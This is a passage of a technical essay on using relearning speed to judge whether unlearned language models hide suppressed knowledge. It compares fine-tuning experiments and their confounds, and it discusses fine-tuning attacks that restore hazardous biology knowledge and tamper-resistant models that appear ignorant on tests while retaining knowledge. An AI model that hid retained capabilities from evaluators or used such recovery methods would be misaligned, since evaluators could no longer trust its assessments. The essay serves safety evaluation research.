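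After that, the experimenter fine-tunes each model on the subject's text, checks its score every few steps and notes how many tokens it had read when it reached the target. The order of the text and some other details depend on chance, so the experimenter repeats each run with several random seeds and averages the counts. If the suppressed model needs *T_S* tokens and the never-learned model *T_N*, the relearning ratio is

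$$r = \frac{T_S}{T_N}$$

If the suppressed model returns to the baseline's loss on medical articles after 2 million tokens and the never-learned model reaches it after 40 million, the ratio *r* is 0.05. A ratio near 1 means that the suppressed model relearned no faster than the never-learned model. Ebbinghaus's savings, 100(1 − *r*), are 95% in this example.

Sometimes the text or the computing budget runs out before the never-learned model reaches the target. The experimenter then knows only that *T_N* is larger than the number of tokens used, which gives an upper bound on *r*. If the suppressed model reaches the target after 20 million tokens and the never-learned model still hasn't after 300 million, *r* is below 0.067, but it could be 0.05 or 0.005. A smaller problem is that the model trains on a short fine-tuning set more than once, so the token count keeps growing although the model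 gets no new information.

Both counts also depend on the experimenter's skill at fine-tuning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried seven relearning set-ups on an open model with 2 billion parameters, varying the mixture of text, its format and the learning rate. They found that an unlearning method could resist relearning in some set-ups but not in another. A measured *T_S* or *T_N* is therefore the fewest tokens that anyone has managed so far.

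Three experiments have compared suppressed and never-learned models in this way, and no two of them followed the same procedure:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Proxy biology | Medicine | Korean; multiplication and division |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 100 million; 300 million |
| Where fine-tuning stops | After 10,000 steps | When the model matches the unfiltered baseline | After 500 steps |
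| Learning rate | One for all models | The fastest of a range | Ten tried, best score at each check |
| Measure | Accuracy on an exam | Loss on medical articles | Loss (Korean), accuracy (arithmetic) |

Only Rathi and Radford trained their models to a target, so only their figures give *r* directly. The other two pairs of numbers are scores after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. That design is easier to run because it doesn't require waiting for the slowest model to reach a target, but it doesn't show how much more fine-tuning that model would have needed.

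### Where the ratio comes from

Unlearning researchers used relearning as a check before they worked on language models. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2020), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto tried to make image classifiers forget some of their training images. One of their measures was relearn time, the number of passes through the forgotten images needed to bring the loss on them back down to a fixed threshold. A short relearn time suggested that the classifier had kept some information about those images.

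A relearn time is hard to interpret by itself, because some things are simply easy to learn. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues dealt with this in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (2022) by dividing it by the relearn time of a model that had never seen the forgotten data. They called the result the anamnesis index, after the Greek word for recollection:

$$\text{AIN} = \frac{t(M_u)}{t(M_s)}$$

Here *M_u* is the unlearned model, *M_s* is a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data, and *t* is the number of batches of examples a model needs to come within a small margin of the original model's accuracy. The index is the same as *r*, except for the margin and its use of batches instead of tokens. Chundawat and colleagues considered 1 ideal. An index well below 1 suggested leftover information, while one well above 1 suggested that unlearning had damaged the model so heavily that an outsider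 might notice.

The same caution applies to language models. If a suppressed model has a ratio of 3, the suppression probably broke something besides its knowledge of the subject, and the fine-tuning had to repair that as well. The ratio doesn't mean the model is three times as ignorant as one that never learned the subject.

Training *M_s* from scratch takes little compute for a small image classifier, but for a language model it requires a second pretraining run, so the early controlled comparisons used very small models. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin wrapper, based partly on an experiment they called reverse fine-tuning. They pretrained small networks on invented tasks, such as counting how often a certain letter occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned them until they no longer did the task. When they fine-tuned the networks on the original task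 again, the ability came back in few steps.

They did the same with models trained on simple children's stories, some of which had a plot twist. Fine-tuning stopped the models from writing twists, and reverse fine-tuning brought the twists back. This time they also tested a control model whose pretraining stories contained no twists, so it was effectively a never-learned model. It learned twists more slowly than the suppressed models relearned them.

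Unlike the larger experiments, the synthetic ones used networks small enough, and tasks defined exactly enough, for Jain and colleagues to look inside. They found the original mechanism still in place under the wrapper, so their label "hidden" rests on this evidence as well as on the training history and the speed of recovery. But counting letters is one short procedure, and a plot twist is closer to a habit of style than to a body of facts, so neither shows how long a model would take to relearn medicine.

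### Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology

O'Brien and colleagues ran a much larger test on the *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned each model on the on-topic papers from which they had drawn their blocklist. Each run made two passes over the papers, for a total of about 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. Two runs per model adjusted all the parameters, and two trained only low-rank adapters. The team measured the exam score during training, both with the answer options shown and with them hidden.

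The filtered models' scores stayed low through all 10,000 steps, while the circuit-broken versions of the unfiltered baseline recovered far sooner. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models outperformed post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. If so, the circuit-broken models recovered within roughly the first thousand steps, or about 30 million tokens, and *r* is at most about 0.1. This bound is derived from the reported factor of ten because they set no target and stopped every run at the same point.

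The starting scores make the result look stronger. With the options shown, the circuit-broken models started with lower scores than the filtered ones but still reached the same level first.

The learning rate is a weaker part of the design. O'Brien and colleagues used the same one for every model, and the filtered models might have learned faster at another. The published runs don't show how much faster. A gap of more than ten times would probably remain after somewhat better tuning, but the bound of 0.1 is not precise. The exam also leaves little room to measure relearning, because the filtered models started only 8 or 9 points below the unfiltered baseline with the options shown and about 10 to 12 points below it with them hidden.

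O'Brien and colleagues question how much 10,000 steps amount to, because anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand with the same equipment and know-how. They think good text on the subject is the scarcer resource, and mention that the exam and its accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. That is a reason to count tokens of distinct text as well as steps.

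The filtered models with added circuit breaking were more resistant, across the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, than models with only one of the two safeguards. They had little knowledge of the subject to hide, so the added resistance probably comes from their scrambled activations, which fine-tuning has to straighten out before the model can learn anything from the text. A suppressed model also needs this extra training, while an ordinary never-learned model doesn't. The extra training raises *T_S* and pushes *r* up, towards the verdict that the knowledge is absent. A low *r* is therefore stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because the suppressed model relearned quickly despite needing the extra training.

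### One suppressed model, three ratios

Rathi and Radford followed the procedure most closely. They fine-tuned their models on medical research articles until the loss matched that of the unfiltered baseline, and counted the tokens this took. The suppressed model had been treated with RMU, which pushes a model's activations on medical text towards a random point. They compared it with three never-learned models, which they had pretrained with document filtering, loss masking and token removal respectively.

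The paper doesn't explicitly state which model RMU was applied to, but it was almost certainly the unfiltered baseline. The paper describes RMU as an alternative to filtering, so applying it to filtered models would have made little sense as a comparison. It would also have given three series of RMU models, one for each filtered series, and the paper reports only one.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than the model with document filtering, 3 times fewer than the one with loss masking and 13 times fewer than the one with token removal. The ratios follow by dividing 1 by each figure:

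| Never-learned model in the denominator | RMU model needed | *r* | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times fewer tokens | 0.67 | 33% |
| Loss masking | 3 times fewer tokens | 0.33 | 67% |
| Token removal | 13 times fewer tokens | 0.08 | 92% |

The same suppressed model, trained with RMU, appears in every row. Suppose an evaluator had decided beforehand that a ratio below 0.5 means hidden knowledge. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the RMU model lacks the knowledge if the reference were the document-filtered model, but would conclude that the knowledge is hidden if the reference were either of the other two never-learned models. A claim such as "relearns three times as fast" is therefore close to meaningless unless it names the never-learned model used for comparison.

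The filtered models differ from one another even more than this suggests. To relearn, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. The ratio of the document-filtered model's tokens to the token-removal model's is therefore 0.12. An evaluator who didn't know the document-filtered model's history would take it for a suppressed model, although its builders never suppressed anything.

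The likely explanation is that the document-filtered model, which could already name a correct treatment for a blood clot, started fine-tuning with part of the subject learned. Token removal leaves the least behind, but it isn't always the right reference. A model trained with token removal has to learn the vocabulary from nothing, along with the facts, whereas a model trained with loss masking has already read the words. The right reference depends on whether the evaluator takes a person "without medical knowledge" to be somebody who has never heard the word *thrombus* or somebody who has heard it but doesn't know how to treat one. Token removal is the stricter comparison for a claim that unlearning worked as well as never having had the text.

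Compute slowdown, which compares pretraining runs, predicts these figures poorly. By that measure, token removal was more than 200 times as strong as document filtering, but the two models differ only about ninefold in fine-tuning.

The smaller ratios are uncertain for two reasons. Rathi and Radford write that they chose the learning rate for each model, but their appendix lists a single rate for each model size. If the RMU model and the three filtered models shared a rate, some of the differences could come from tuning. Rathi and Radford also mention no repeated runs for this comparison, although they repeated their refusal training with three seeds. A fair amount of noise could explain a factor of 1.5, but not a factor of 13.

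The ratio also changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models of every kind needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute. The drop was steepest for RMU, so the gap between suppressed and never-learned models widened with size. A ratio from a pair of small models, which is what most laboratories can afford, therefore probably understates how fast a large suppressed model would recover compared with a large filtered one. No one has published the same comparison above 1.8 billion parameters with tuned learning rates.

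### An immediate drop and a gradual one

The loss curves also have different shapes. The RMU model started with by far the highest loss on medical text and improved steeply within a couple of steps. The filtered models improved slowly and steadily over the whole run.

RMU left the later layers unchanged, so once fine-tuning repairs the activations that reach them, all the knowledge they contribute becomes available again at once. A filtered model has no such knowledge stored in its later layers, so it has to learn each association, such as one between a drug and a disease, from the fine-tuning text.

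The steep drop in the RMU model's loss partly reflects hidden knowledge, but much of it has little to do with medicine. The first few steps of fine-tuning mostly restored the grammar and common words of medical text, which a model that never learned medicine already has. The curve is more informative after the two models have passed the same loss, because by then both know English and only one of them ever knew medicine.

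This also makes the choice of target more important than it seems. In an invented example with the same general pattern, the suppressed model starts at a loss of 10.7, the never-learned model starts at 3.6, and the unfiltered baseline is at 2.5.

| Target loss | Tokens, suppressed model | Tokens, never-learned model | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.4 million | 0.2 million | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 2 million | 8 million | 0.25 |
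| 2.5 | 10 million | 30 million | 0.33 |

Which model appears to relearn faster depends on the target loss. With the easy target of 3.5, the never-learned model is already close to the target before training, and the suppressed model looks slow because it has to recover from the damage. With either of the harder targets, the suppressed model looks fast. Publishing the whole loss curve avoids this problem, as would starting both models from the same loss, if that is possible.

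### Models that behave alike and relearn differently

Lee and colleagues trained a suppressed model to behave just like a never-learned one, both on the subject and on everything else, before comparing how fast the two relearned.

Lee and colleagues used two harmless subjects, Korean and arithmetic. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. For arithmetic, they trained a model with 300 million parameters on ordinary English text mixed with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems. Its never-learned counterpart trained only on the addition and subtraction problems, with more English replacing the others. Some problems were equations and some were short stories about people with marbles. Lee and colleagues call the never-learned model the oracle, since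 it shows how a perfectly unlearned model would behave.

The next step uses distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". For each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability *p*(*v*) to every possible next token *v* and the student gives *q*(*v*). Training lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

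The divergence is zero only if the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. Suppose the teacher is an oracle that can't read a Korean sentence and splits its probability evenly between two tokens. A student that has learned Korean puts 0.9 on the correct token and 0.1 on the other. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Training pushes the student towards being as unsure as the oracle.

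Lee and colleagues distilled the oracle into two students. One had learned Korean (or multiplication and division) in pretraining. The other had the same design but started from random parameters. Both trained on the same mixture of English and Korean text, or of English and all four operations, until their divergence from the oracle was close to zero. The oracle and both students then gave nearly the same answers, but only the first student had once known the subject.

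Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on the missing subject for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic mixed with English. They ran each model at ten learning rates, checked it every five steps and took the best score across the rates at each check. This can give higher scores than picking one rate per model, because the best rate can differ between early and late in the run.

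The student that had once known the subject relearned it quickly. The oracle and the student that started from random parameters were both much slower, and their curves nearly coincided. This pattern held for both subjects and at every learning rate. The results appear as curves without token counts, so there is no ratio to compare with the RMU model's 0.67, 0.33 and 0.08.

The random student makes the experiment convincing, because without it distillation itself could explain the fast relearning. Both students had the same teacher and the same training text but started from different parameters, so the faster relearning has to come from something in the old parameters that the matching didn't remove. A difference in the amount of training can't be the main explanation either. The English-only oracle had read half as many tokens as the bilingual model, but the two arithmetic models had trained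 for the same 1,000 steps, and the result was the same.

So no exam on Korean could have told the three models apart beforehand, and neither could their loss on Korean text, at least on text like that used for the matching. This is the strongest evidence so far that relearning speed reflects something that a model's behaviour doesn't show. It is less clear what that is. It could be Korean vocabulary and grammar that are still stored but disconnected from the output, or it could be parameters that merely make Korean easier to learn.

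The models are tiny, and their subjects are easier to separate from the rest of the corpus than medicine is, since English documents seldom depend on Korean but biology often depends on medicine. The arithmetic subject covers only the 400 multiplication problems that use whole numbers from 1 to 20. Nobody has tested whether a suppressed and a never-learned model of several billion parameters would behave this way after being matched on medicine.

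### Copying a suppressed model into new parameters

If the old parameters carry the advantage, copying only the behaviour into new parameters should not transfer it. Lee and colleagues tested this with ordinary unlearning in place of the oracle. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model, and multiplication and division in the arithmetic model. They used RMU, gradient ascent combined with normal training on the material to keep, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the unwanted material. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about what an even spread over the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would give, while the loss on English hardly changed.

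All the suppressed models relearned quickly. Lee and colleagues then distilled each of them into a model with random parameters. These students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as the filtered model, which had been pretrained without the subject. The exception was RMU on arithmetic, where the student was slower than its teacher but clearly faster than the filtered model. RMU had worked badly on arithmetic, leaving the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. A teacher that still gets some multiplication problems right can pass a little of that ability on to its student.

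This offers another way to make a never-learned model. It still takes about as much compute as a pretraining run, but nobody has to sort the corpus, since the unlearning step needs labels for less than 0.01% of it. The label "absent" is harder to defend than for a filtered model, because the student's training data included Korean text throughout, although it was trained to match a teacher whose outputs no longer showed knowledge of Korean. The evidence that the student lacks Korean is its slow relearning, so that evidence can't be used to check a test based on relearning speed.

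Lee and colleagues also made models that lie in between. Before distilling, they mixed the suppressed model's parameters *θ* with random noise *N*:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

With *α* at 0 the suppressed model stays as it was, and as *α* grows there is less of it left (*β* sets the size of the noise and matters less). They then distilled the suppressed model back into its damaged copy, until the copy had regained 95% of the teacher's score on the material to keep or had gone through the pretraining data once. To grade the outcome, they placed each model on a scale between its two neighbours:

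$$R = \frac{P_{\text{noised}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

where *P* is a model's performance on the unwanted subject after a fixed amount of relearning. If the suppressed model gets back to 80% on multiplication, the filtered model reaches 20% and the noised model 50%, *R* is 0.5. Like the relearning ratio, it uses a never-learned model as the yardstick, but it compares scores after equal fine-tuning, not the fine-tuning needed for equal scores.

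With Korean, *R* rose roughly linearly as *α* went from 0.1 to 0.8. With arithmetic, the models gained little resistance until *α* reached about 0.55. Relearning speed therefore varies continuously between the suppressed model and the filtered one, so an elicitation test that returns "hidden" or "absent" needs a cutoff. Running a given test on a series of models with increasing noise would show where its cutoff falls.

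So far such a series exists only for the small models. When Lee and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, they could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what its developers had used for pretraining. At an *α* of 0.25, the model's accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 55% to 49%. At 0.6, a setting from which the small models had recovered, it fell to chance, 25%.

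## When relearning speed gives the wrong answer

A cutoff on the relearning ratio can be wrong in both directions, because it treats fast relearning as evidence of stored knowledge and slow relearning as evidence that there is none. Some never-learned models catch up within a few steps of fine-tuning, and some models relearn slowly for reasons that have little to do with their stored knowledge.

A model with an unusual relearning speed can cause different errors depending on whether it is under test or serving as the reference. If a never-learned model under test relearns unusually fast, it looks like a suppressed model, which is a false positive. If the same model is the reference, suppressed models look slow by comparison and the test may classify them as never-learned, which is a false negative. An unusually slow reference makes every other model look fast, including models that never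 learned the subject.

### Never-learned models that relearn fast

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, filtering out medicine as Rathi and Radford did. They used a classifier to rank the documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones until a fifth of all tokens was gone. On a test sample, this cut caught 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical.

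They then fine-tuned the models on PubMed research articles and counted the tokens each needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss on articles held back for testing. They searched for the fastest learning rate for each model and averaged the counts over three random orders of the text. The comparison also included a model with token removal, a filtered model that they treated with RMU after pretraining, and a filtered model that went through gradient ascent on medical text during pretraining. The counts are in millions of tokens:

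| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest document-filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning, which is two or three steps of 40,960 tokens each and about as much text as one novel. That is too little to learn medicine from, so an evaluator who didn't know how Glarou and Jaggi had made the model would probably conclude that it had known medicine all along.

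The model started only slightly behind the baseline. Its loss on PubMed articles was 0.21 higher, which means it typically gave the correct next token about 81% of the probability that the baseline did. Most of the words in a medical article are ordinary English, which both models had already learned. The baseline had trained on web pages, not mainly on journal articles, so it wasn't especially good at predicting journal articles. A few training steps could probably close the gap by adapting the model to the way researchers write, without teaching it any medicine.

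The question-answering results support this reading. Glarou and Jaggi also measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical exam and health questions, without showing it any options. For the three smaller sizes, they reported this loss when the filtered model first matched the baseline on PubMed. By then, the 521-million-parameter model's gap to the baseline on the questions had grown from 1.37 to 1.54. The gaps for the two smaller models had also grown slightly, from 1.36 to 1.39 and from 1.26 to 1.32. Fine-tuning had closed the gap on articles without narrowing the gap on questions, so the fast recovery wasn't a recovery of medical knowledge.

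Medical text that the filter missed could also make a filtered model relearn quickly. If the shares from the test sample hold for the whole corpus, about 0.1% of the remaining text is medical. The largest model trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, so these would have included more than 20 million tokens of medical text, about 200 times what it needed in fine-tuning. This is a rough estimate, because it treats shares of documents as shares of tokens and relies on a language model's labels for what counts as medical. Still, a filter that misses only one medical document in a hundred can let through far more medical text than the relearning test uses.

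### What neighbouring knowledge can do

Text about subjects close to the missing one can also speed up relearning. A model that knows how a dog's kidneys work, for example, needs little training to learn about human kidneys. Glarou and Jaggi counted veterinary medicine as non-medical, although their broad cut probably removed much of it as well.

An experiment on image classifiers isolates this effect because the missing subject can't leak into the training data. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) trained classifiers on collections of labelled photographs after removing every picture of one class, such as horses. In these classifiers, a feature extractor turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final layer, the head, turns those numbers into a score for each class.

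The relearning procedure uses random lists of numbers instead of pictures. It feeds the lists to the head and sorts them by how confidently the head assigns each one to a class. The lists classified most confidently keep the labels the head gave them, and those classified least confidently are labeled "horse". The procedure then trains the head on these lists without changing the feature extractor. Afterwards, the experimenters test the classifier on real photographs.

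Before this, the retrained classifiers recognised none of the pictures from the missing class. Afterwards, they recognised on average 33% of them on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 47% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 39% on TinyImageNet (two hundred classes). Results for single classes on CIFAR-100 ranged from 26% to 80%. These models had never been trained on the missing class, so the improvement could not have come from recovering knowledge of it.

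The likely explanation is that a feature extractor trained on deer and dogs already represents legs and fur, so a horse lands somewhere between the known animals, where the head gives no class high confidence. The procedure then attaches the missing class's label to this region. Dehghani and colleagues found that a classifier that had unlearned a class averaged 26% confidence on pictures from that class, compared with 96% on pictures it classified correctly. They also replaced the head's weights for the missing class with random ones. In one case, the retrained classifier still reached 49% on the class, against 38% with the original weights, so the recovery didn't depend on any trace of the class in the head.

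After the recovery, the head also labels some other pictures "horse". On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 80% to 73%. The amount of recovery also depends heavily on the procedure. Building a template from five real pictures of the missing class instead brought the same retrained classifiers to 11% on CIFAR-10, 40% on CIFAR-100 and 4% on TinyImageNet. These figures measure how much accuracy comes back, not how fast, but a test based on speed would face the same problem if the recovery relies mostly on neighbouring knowledge.

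Dehghani and colleagues deal with this by subtracting whatever a never-learned model recovers. They first combine the gain on the missing class, *G*, with the share of performance that the model keeps on the other classes, *K*, which is 1 minus the drop in accuracy:

$$RS = \frac{2KG}{K+G}$$

This relearning score is high only if both parts are high. They then subtract the score of a classifier retrained without the same class. Their average accuracies on CIFAR-10 give the retrained classifier a score of about 0.49. A method called Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate an incompetent one on the pictures it should forget, scores about 0.95, an excess of 0.46. A method that continues training the model on only the other classes scores about 0.48. That model recovered a third of the forgotten pictures, but a model never trained on them does the same, so the recovery alone doesn't show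 that unlearning failed.

When Dehghani and colleagues removed five or ten classes at once from CIFAR-100, the retrained classifiers recovered nothing under the procedure with random numbers. Pictures from the missing classes still look unfamiliar to these classifiers, but that no longer identifies which class a picture belongs to. In the five-class version, a classifier unlearned with a method called DELETE also recovered nothing, although five real pictures per class brought it back to 39%, against 8% for the retrained model. Removing several classes at once therefore reduced false positives but created false negatives. Dehghani and colleagues call the multi-class version the more fragile test.

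### When the test does the teaching

In the image experiment, the procedure teaches the never-learned model one new fact, that the unfamiliar pictures are horses. Fine-tuning a language model on research articles teaches it much more, including their style and vocabulary. Every relearning test teaches something, so we should expect some gain even from a model with no hidden knowledge.

Exam scores can mislead in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a disturbance to their models' internal activity that would make the models answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied it to other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the answer options were visible, but not when they were hidden. The researchers suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice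 version would have seen a filtered model's score jump after 32 examples, which usually suggests hidden knowledge.

### Models that relearn slowly for other reasons

The slowest model in Glarou and Jaggi's table needed 2.09 million tokens at 1.03 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the model with filtering alone. They trained it by inserting one step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, using the most clearly medical of the documents they had filtered out. These extra steps made medical text less probable and added about 2% to the computation.

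Neither model learned medicine in the ordinary way, so ignorance can't explain why the gradient-ascent model takes 20 times as long to relearn it as the document-filtered model. The gradient-ascent model also isn't a clean never-learned model, because it was trained on medical text, though only to avoid it. Using it as the reference would make the document-filtered model look suppressed, with a relearning ratio of 0.05, lower than the 0.08 that Rathi and Radford's suppressed model scored against token removal.

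A result from Glarou and Jaggi suggests that a high starting loss does not explain why the model with gradient ascent relearned slowly. At 1.03 billion parameters, that model began with a PubMed loss 8.04 above the baseline, whereas the filtered model began only 0.21 above it. The optimizer, the rule that turns each batch into a change of the parameters, keeps a running record of past changes. In their main models, the ordinary steps and the gradient ascent steps had separate records. When they made both kinds of step share one record in a model with 113 million parameters, the loss on medical text was 10.99 above the baseline, compared with 0.47 for separate records. Yet both models took about 1.6 times as many tokens to relearn as the model with filtering alone, and the additional loss was almost gone after a few steps.

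The timing of the gradient ascent seems to matter more. When Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a finished filtered model with 521 million parameters, the model needed only 1.06 times as many tokens to relearn as the one with filtering alone. Gradient ascent during pretraining gave a factor of 13.5 at the same size. General damage isn't a good explanation, because the slow models predicted non-medical text almost as well as the baseline. Perhaps the rest of the network developed in a way that makes medical text hard to fit in, but Glarou and Jaggi leave the mechanism open.

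After 16 million tokens of fine-tuning at the largest size, the model with gradient ascent did about as well on medical questions as the model with token removal, even though it had needed nine times as many tokens to reach the PubMed target. Estimates of how long a model takes to become useful on medicine would therefore differ greatly depending on which measure was used.

### RMU on a model with nothing to hide

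The RMU column in the table isn't evidence about how fast hidden knowledge returns, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that they had already filtered. That model never learned medicine in ordinary pretraining, so its 0.15 million tokens don't measure how fast a suppressed model relearns.

The result is still useful as a control because it shows how much RMU slows relearning in a model that has little to recover. At every size, this model needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens as a model with filtering alone, presumably because fine-tuning first had to repair the scrambled activations. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, a document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the suppressed RMU model. If the two experiments are comparable, the stored knowledge sped up relearning more than the damage slowed it. They use the same subject and similar models, but at the largest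 size the difference between RMU and filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's table is little more than one fine-tuning step, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Gradient ascent on a model that also learns medicine would test directly for false negatives. Glarou and Jaggi tried this at 113 million parameters, running the ascent steps alongside pretraining on the full corpus. This made medicine harder to recover, but combining ascent with filtering gave more resistance for the same loss of general ability. They suspect that a larger model might have room to learn medicine from the ordinary steps and keep it despite the suppression. Such a model would have the knowledge but relearn slowly, so a test based on relearning speed would miss it.

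### Resistance as a training goal

Some researchers train models specifically to relearn slowly. In tamper-resistant training, the builder simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the unwanted subject, and adjusts the model so that the simulated fine-tuning achieves little. Henderson and colleagues worked on this in 2023, and Tamirisa and colleagues published a version for language models in 2025. A model trained this way could retain everything it learned in pretraining and still appear ignorant on a relearning test.

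So far, the resistance has mostly failed to last beyond a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues left Tamirisa and colleagues' method out of their comparison because it is delicate and needs a lot of compute, and because others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and harmed the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Glarou and Jaggi cite Qi and colleagues (2025), who found that stronger fine-tuning set-ups substantially reduced the durability earlier papers had reported.

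These methods can mislead a calibration test even though they are weak, because a model that resists one kind of fine-tuning and gives way to another has no single relearning speed. If an evaluator happens to use fine-tuning close to the simulated attack, the model will seem to lack the knowledge, and the evaluator can't know that a different learning rate would have restored it. Slow relearning is therefore evidence of ignorance only if the evaluator has tried hard to make the model relearn quickly.

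False information may also slow a model's learning slightly. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on papers with deliberate errors, the models seemed slightly slower to learn the real subject in fine-tuning. The effect could be noise, and the researchers saw no convincing advantage over filtering alone.

### Less than the reference, or more

A comparison with a never-learned model can also come out on different sides of 1 for the same method. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, worked with models that generate pictures. They used several unlearning methods to stop one model from drawing the digit 1 and another from drawing faces labelled male. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 examples of what it had unlearned, did the same to a reference that had trained without those pictures, and compared the results:

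$$\Delta = \frac{|p_{50}-p_0|}{|p^{\text{ref}}_{50}-p^{\text{ref}}_0|}$$

Here *p₀* and *p₅₀* are the shares of generated pictures that show the unwanted kind before and after the 50 steps, and "ref" marks the reference. If the unlearned model goes from 0 to 60% and the reference from 0 to 40%, Δ is 1.5. A value well above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still had something the reference lacked. For the relearning ratio, by contrast, a low value suggests hidden knowledge.

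All six methods had values between 0 and 0.32 for the digits, and all four had values between 1.33 and 1.53 for the faces. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the models had really unlearned the digit but still encoded the faces.

The conclusion about the digit is doubtful. A model that had lost the digit should behave like the reference and score about 1, so a score of 0.3 means that something made it slower than a model that had never seen the digit 1. The model that scored 0 had gone through simple gradient ascent, and its pictures were so bad that their distance from real ones, on a standard quality measure, had risen from 20.7 to 612. A model that can't draw any digits won't relearn a particular one in 50 steps. But four of the other models drew about as well as the original and still scored between 0.26 and 0.29, so this kind of damage doesn't explain their scores.

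Chance could explain some of it. Mandal and Gottwald ran each model once and judged it from 128 generated pictures. All the digit models share one reference run, so an unusually quick reference would lower all six values together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The image classifiers show a similar pattern. A method that combines gradient ascent on the unwanted class with ordinary training on the rest recovered 23% of the missing pictures on CIFAR-10, compared with 33% for the retrained reference. Dehghani and colleagues plotted the features for one class and found that the method scattered its pictures among the other classes. Bad Teacher left them in a tight cluster, and its accuracy on that class rose from 0 to 99.8% after relearning. Scattering the features may destroy the knowledge, or it may only make the knowledge harder to recover by retraining the head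 alone. The relearning result is consistent with either explanation.

### 0.10 million tokens or more than 300 million

Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still had low scores after 305 million, about 3,000 times as many. Both teams filtered a subject out of the corpus and then fine-tuned on it, so at first sight one of them must be wrong. The experiments are so unlike each other, though, that both results can be right:

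| | Glarou and Jaggi | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Medicine | Proxy biology |
| Parameters | 1.03 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Filter | Removes 20% of tokens | Removes 8 to 9% of documents (strong filter) |
| Measure | Loss on research articles | Accuracy on an exam |
| Gap to the baseline before fine-tuning | 0.21 in loss | 8 to 12 percentage points |
| Learning rate | Best one found for each model | One for all models |

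Model size is the easiest explanation to reject, because in Glarou and Jaggi's table the token count for document filtering stays flat or falls slightly as the models grow ninefold. If that trend continued, a model with 6.9 billion parameters would need no more than 0.10 million tokens.

Filter strength probably explains little, too. Glarou and Jaggi removed a larger share of the corpus than O'Brien and colleagues did, and their filter caught about as much of its subject as the O'Brien blocklist. In their own comparison of filters, replacing document filtering with token removal raised the count from 0.10 to 0.23 million tokens, far short of a factor of 3,000.

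The difference in measure has the best support, because it appears within a single experiment. Glarou and Jaggi's smaller filtered models matched the baseline on articles while the gap on questions had not narrowed. If Glarou and Jaggi had counted tokens until the models caught up on questions, their figure would have been much larger. How much larger is unknown, and their longest run stopped at 16 million tokens, a nineteenth of what O'Brien and colleagues used.

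The learning rate may account for part of the rest. In Glarou and Jaggi's search, a model trained at the rate just above or just below the best one reached the target more slowly or not at all within the budget. O'Brien and colleagues used only one rate, so some of the resistance they measured may come from that choice.

The remaining possible explanation is the difference in subject. Medicine turns up all over the web, in news stories, recipes and diaries, while the biology exam asks about specialised research that ordinary pages seldom mention. A filter plausibly leaves behind more material that helps with medicine, but neither team tested the other's subject, so the two papers can't confirm this. Anyone could check the measure directly by fine-tuning the published *Deep Ignorance* models again and recording both the loss on unseen biology papers and the exam score.

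### Checks that expose each error

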